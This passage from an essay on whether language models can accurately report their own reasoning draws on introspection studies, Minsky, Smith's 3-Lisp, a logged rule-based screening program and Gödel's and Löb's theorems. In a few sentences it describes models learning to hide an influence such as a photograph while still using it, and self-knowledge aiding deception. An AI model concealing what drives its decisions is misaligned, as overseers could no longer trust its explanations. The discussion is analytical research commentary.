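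If this is right, it may explain why a model can write down an intermediate result but not describe the calculation behind it. Only the result would be in the part that the model can put into words. But a concept can be ready for expression without the model recognising it as its own thought, as in the example of "love". Methods that turn activations into words also need careful checking. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites evidence that it is possible to pass standard tests of such methods without any access to the activations. From the wider research, it concludes that models can have privileged access on some tasks, under favourable conditions, but not reliably.

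*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) looked for the parts of a model that produce its reports. The researchers altered activations at one position in a text without changing the words, then asked the model whether and where they had intervened. An answer that names a position is easier to score than a description of a thought. Some components affected whether the model reported an intervention, and others affected which position it named, which supports the idea that the reports depend on internal states. The interventions were artificial, so the study can't show whether the same components help a model report its ordinary reasoning.

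A state can also affect a model's behaviour without appearing in its reports. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) planted patterns associated with pain, which changed the model's behaviour. The researchers could still detect the pattern at the point where the model formed its answer. However they asked, the model reported pain no more often than in matched control trials, with one exception, an excess of 2.2 percentage points. They could train the model to name the state without error, so the information was available to it.

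## What human limits imply for machines that inspect their own reasoning

Computer scientists have long studied how to build programs that can inspect their own calculations, though nobody designed language models to do this. In *Matter, Mind and Models* (1965), the artificial intelligence researcher Marvin Minsky considered what a machine would need to answer questions about itself. He defined a model of a thing as something a person can use to answer the questions that interest her about that thing. A person who says how tall she is consults her model of herself. To say what kind of thing she is, she has to describe that model, so she also needs a model of that model. Minsky concluded that how strongly a person or machine believes something about its own nature shows only what its self-model is like.

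Minsky pointed out that a machine can contain a complete model of itself without paradox, although this may seem to require an endless series of models within models. Someone can build a machine that prints a full description of itself and also does other calculations. The machine can use the description to work out what it would do in an imagined situation. It can't analyse every step as it takes it, because it would never get past the first one. But if it has enough memory, it can store a past state and examine that in full.

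Minsky also compared human thinking to two ways of running a program. An interpreter carries out a program's instructions as it reads them, whereas a compiler translates them beforehand into code that runs faster. A beginning pianist looks up a memorised rule for every note, but with practice she stops consulting them. Minsky suggested that people may be conscious of their thinking to the extent that it works like an interpreter, which can examine the next step before taking it. This was speculation, but it fits the later finding that people have more trouble reporting the steps of a task after practice.

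### A program that can change its own interpreter

In *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages*, Brian Cantwell Smith (1982) set out to build a language whose programs could inspect and alter their own operation, an ability he called reflection. In *Reflection and Semantics in Lisp*, Smith (1984) explains what reflection requires with the example of someone who capsizes a canoe and swims ashore to work out what went wrong. She needs a description of what she was doing when she capsized; a general description of herself won't help. She also needs a place to think away from the rapids, and her conclusions have to change how she paddles.

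Smith's language, 3-Lisp, gives programs all of these. While an interpreter runs a program, it keeps track of the value of each name (the environment) and of what remains to be done with the current result (the continuation). Programs in most languages can't access either. In 3-Lisp, a program can call a special procedure that receives both and runs as part of the interpreter.

One of Smith's example programs calculates 2 + 3 × 4/(x − 1), which requires dividing by zero when x is 1. When that happens, the program calls a procedure that discards the remaining division and multiplication. The procedure passes the number 15 to a continuation saved earlier, which contains only the addition, so the program returns 17. The program has changed its own calculation partway through, using an accurate description of what it was about to do.

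John McCarthy, another founder of artificial intelligence, wanted robots to know a great deal about their own minds. In *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States* (1995), he wrote that some useful abilities that people lack were already feasible in limited settings, though no program yet had everything he described. In *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs* (1995), he proposed that a robot should keep a journal of its beliefs, observations and actions, observe how it had reached its beliefs, and be able to answer the question "Why don't I believe P?"

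### Answering "why?" from a log

A simple program can already do some of this. Suppose one screens applicants for a driving job by trying these rules in order until it reaches a decision:

1. If the licence has expired, the applicant has no valid licence.
2. If the job involves driving and the applicant has no valid licence, he is not eligible.
3. If he is not eligible, reject him.
4. If the application was late, reject him.
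5. Otherwise, invite him to an interview.

The program logs each conclusion and where it came from.

| Entry | Conclusion | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The job involves driving | Job description |
| 2 | The licence has expired | Application form |
| 3 | He has no valid licence | Rule 1, entry 2 |
| 4 | He is not eligible | Rule 2, entries 1 and 3 |
| 5 | Reject him | Rule 3, entry 4 |

If someone asks why the program rejected the applicant, it finds entry 5 and prints rule 3 and entry 4. If they ask why he wasn't eligible, it prints rule 2 and entries 1 and 3. If they ask why it didn't invite him to an interview, it finds the rule for interviews and reports that an earlier rule had rejected him.

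Suppose the application was also late. The program never reached rule 4, so the log has no entry for the deadline. The log correctly records how the program decided, but the applicant may want to know whether a valid licence would have got him an interview. If the program changes entry 2 and runs again, it will reject him for being late. Even a complete record of steps doesn't show what would have changed the result. Anna, the recruiter, can't start again with one detail changed, because she has already read the file.

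A reader also can't learn from the log why the programmers chose these rules. Smith had a working version of 3-Lisp within a few weeks, then spent most of a year putting into words why he had designed it that way. Some of the ideas the program depended on appeared nowhere in its code.

### Which human limits carry over

People's reports go wrong for several reasons, and a machine may not share all of them. The table compares the logged program with two kinds of neural network. Neural networks, the type of program behind language models, calculate with numbers learned in training instead of following written rules. The table also includes a problem that people don't have, which is a record too detailed to explain anything.

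| Does this limit the machine's reports? | Logged program | Network that answers at once | Network that writes out its steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps leave no record | Rarely | Partly | Partly |
| The record is too fine | No | Yes | Less |
| The reporting part is separate | Rarely | Yes | Partly |
| Plausibility or reward shapes reports | Only by design | Yes | Yes |
| Monitoring is costly | Slightly | Unknown | Yes |

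People forget some steps in their reasoning within seconds and never attend to others. The logged program loses steps only if its programmers allow it. For example, they might save time by adding a rule that rejects applicants for a driving job if their licence has expired, which would remove entries 3 and 4 from the log. Practice has a similar effect on Anna, except that the programmers can remove their shortcut.

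Researchers can save every activation in a neural network, or save its input and random choices and run it again, but the network can't use a record that only the researchers have. In the standard design for language models, what the last layer calculates for one word can affect later words only through the word the model writes. A model may therefore be unable to access some of its own earlier calculations. It can access any steps it writes out, as long as the text remains in its input.

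A record of a network's computation can be too detailed for people to use. A network with 100 layers that each pass on 10,000 numbers would produce a million numbers for every token, or 500 million for an answer of 500 tokens. Nobody could read through them to find out why the network rejected an applicant. A neuroscientist with a recording of every cell in Anna's brain would have the same problem.

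Smith argued that a system needs a theory of itself before it can reason about itself. He could make a program's environment and continuation available to it because computer scientists already described Lisp in those terms. Whatever the theory left out, such as the activity that drives a program, remained inaccessible. No comparable theory explains what a large network's activations mean. Song and colleagues add that most people wouldn't call it introspection if a model could quickly read the value of one of its neurons, because the value is too low-level.

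The logged program avoids the problem because people wrote its rules in words. A network can also write out its steps in words, but there is no guarantee that those words describe its calculations.

**A separate reporter.** The split-brain patient P.S. explained his choice with the half of his brain that hadn't seen the reason for it. In the logged program, too, one part applies the rules and another prints the explanations. If a programmer changes rule 1 to cover licences that will expire within 30 days but forgets to change the logged sentence, the program will wrongly tell some applicants that their licences have expired. Smith's comparison for an account with no connection to the system it describes was a drunk who lectures on the evils of drink without realising that he is talking about himself.

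Ordinary training doesn't require a network's explanations to depend on its calculations, so a language model can add numbers one way and describe another. Experiments with planted concepts suggest that some connection can develop anyway. Lindsey also found that instructions about what to think can affect a model's internal activity. When he told models to think about a word such as "aquariums" while writing an unrelated sentence, their activations represented the word more strongly than when he told them not to think about it, though even then they represented it more than usual. This effect weakly resembles 3-Lisp, in which changing the description of a process changes the process exactly.

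When a network writes out its steps, the text is partly the reasoning itself. But if someone later asks the network about those steps, it may just interpret the text as an outsider would.

People tend to give reasons that sound likely or make them look good. A program whose steps are logged can't judge what sounds likely, but its owners could make it print only reasons that their lawyers had approved. Its reports would then be inaccurate, even though the log was still accurate.

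A language model learns to explain itself from text about people and other machines, and can wrongly apply those descriptions to itself. When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini to estimate its temperature setting, it usually denied having one and sometimes took the question to be about body temperature.

Developers then train models to give answers that people or other programs rate highly. If raters prefer sensible explanations and can't check whether they are true, this training will favour sensible explanations whether or not they are true. Training can also make models say too little. Lindsey found that some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in his tests, and that versions trained to avoid refusing did better. A model may therefore do poorly because it is unwilling to report something it is able to report.

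Having a network write out its reasoning steps doesn't remove this pressure. If developers reward only correct answers, nothing encourages the network to mention an influence it can use without writing it down. If they also penalise it for writing that an applicant's photograph affected its decision, it may learn to stop mentioning the photograph while still being influenced by it.

People work more slowly when they also have to report on what they are doing. Logging takes some time and storage but doesn't change a screening program's conclusions, and saving a network's activations needn't change its answer either. It is less clear whether a network's answer changes when it monitors itself, because the monitoring may need the same layers as the task. Researchers could test this by checking whether a model makes more mistakes when it has to report on a task while doing it. If a network writes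 comments on its own steps, it reads them as it continues, so they can change its reasoning, just as having to explain a judgment can change a person's reasoning.

### Monitoring the monitor

If the screening program had to log every operation, including writing to the log, each entry would require another entry and the program would never finish. Programmers avoid this by logging the inferences but not the logging itself. If they suspect a fault in the log, they can write a second program to monitor the first one for a while.

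3-Lisp seems to have a worse problem. In *The Mystery of the Tower Revealed*, Wand and Friedman explain that every 3-Lisp program is run by an interpreter also written in 3-Lisp, which needs its own interpreter, and so on without end. If each interpreter needed ten operations to carry out one operation of the program below it, three levels of interpreters would need 1,000 operations to carry out one operation of the original program, and with infinitely many levels the program would never start.

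Smith's solution works because nearly all the interpreters do exactly the same thing. Only a limited number of levels at the bottom contain anything particular to the program, so the computer needs to track only those. A program can inspect the procedure that inspects it, and then inspect that inspection, to any depth it needs, without doing all of this in advance.

A machine can have any number of levels of inspection, but that doesn't show that any of them is accurate. If a second monitor has to check the first, something may have to check the second. If the monitor is a log, the checking can stop once a programmer has read the short piece of code that writes the entries. Nobody can read a trained network that way, so researchers have to test it on cases where they already know the truth. A second network could help them find the first one's errors, but only if the two don't make the same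 mistakes.

### What Gödel and Löb showed

Some theorems in logic that limit what a formal system can prove about itself are easily mistaken for limits on self-inspection. They apply to consistent systems, meaning ones that never prove a contradiction, whose rules a computer could follow and which contain enough arithmetic to describe their own proofs. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that no such system can prove its own consistency. In 1955 Martin Löb showed that such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only if it can already prove P.

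Gödel's result follows from Löb's. A consistent system can't prove "0 = 1", so by Löb's theorem it also can't prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1". Since 0 is not 1, that second sentence means that 0 = 1 is not provable, and therefore that the system is consistent.

So a system can't give a general proof of its own soundness, meaning that whatever it proves is true. It can still record every step of a proof and check that each one follows the rules. Whenever such a system can prove P, it can also prove that P is provable. The theorems are even less relevant to the screening program's log, because the program doesn't use arithmetic to reason about proofs and its few rules can be tested one by one.

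The theorems do affect one kind of self-knowledge. McCarthy considered a robot that needs to recognise that it doesn't know someone's telephone number and can't work it out. An inconsistent system can prove anything, so to show that it can't prove some statement, the robot would also have to show that it is consistent. McCarthy's solution was to have the robot conclude only that, if its beliefs are consistent, the number doesn't follow from them, after which it can look the number up.

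McCarthy was reviewing *Shadows of the Mind*, in which the physicist Roger Penrose used Gödel's theorem to argue that human understanding goes beyond anything a computer can do. McCarthy replied that Penrose allowed himself kinds of reasoning that he denied to machines, such as reasoning about theories in general and reaching tentative conclusions. Even if Penrose were right about which truths a machine can recognise, the machine could still keep an accurate record of how it reached a decision. Proving that a system is sound would not show that its explanations are accurate, just as a person can reason correctly and misremember how she did it.

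### Whether machines could do better than people

The best reason to expect machines to do better is that researchers can find out what happened inside them and train them on the answers. Anna seldom learns how much a photograph affected her scores, so she can't correct her beliefs about it. Training language models to report some preferences accurately also made them more accurate about others. A machine could also run copies of itself with one detail changed to answer questions about causes that can't be answered from memory or a log. Its answers would be accurate, but on the definition that Song and colleagues favour, this wouldn't count as introspection if an outsider could run the same copies with no more computation.

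The main reason to doubt that models can be trained to explain their reasoning accurately is that researchers know the right answer mostly for influences they have planted or can vary. A network might learn to report those and still explain everything else as people do. Rewarding explanations that users like could also conflict with training for accuracy. Lindsey also warns that greater self-awareness might help a model deceive people. A model that can tell what influenced it is better able to hide that influence.

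Three experiments would help to decide between these views:

- Train a model to report one kind of influence, such as instilled preferences, and test it on another that people usually miss, such as the order of the options. Any improvement should exceed that of a second model which has had the same training and sees the same text, but has to explain the first model's choices.
- Train two similar models, one on ordinary text and one on text without people's explanations of their own decisions. If only the first makes typically human mistakes about its reasons, it probably learned them from people. If both do, the cause is more likely to lie in the way such networks work or in the rest of their training.
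- Test a model's reports before and after developers train it to please users. If the reports get worse while researchers can still find the same influences in its activations, the training has probably changed what the model says about itself more than what it could say.
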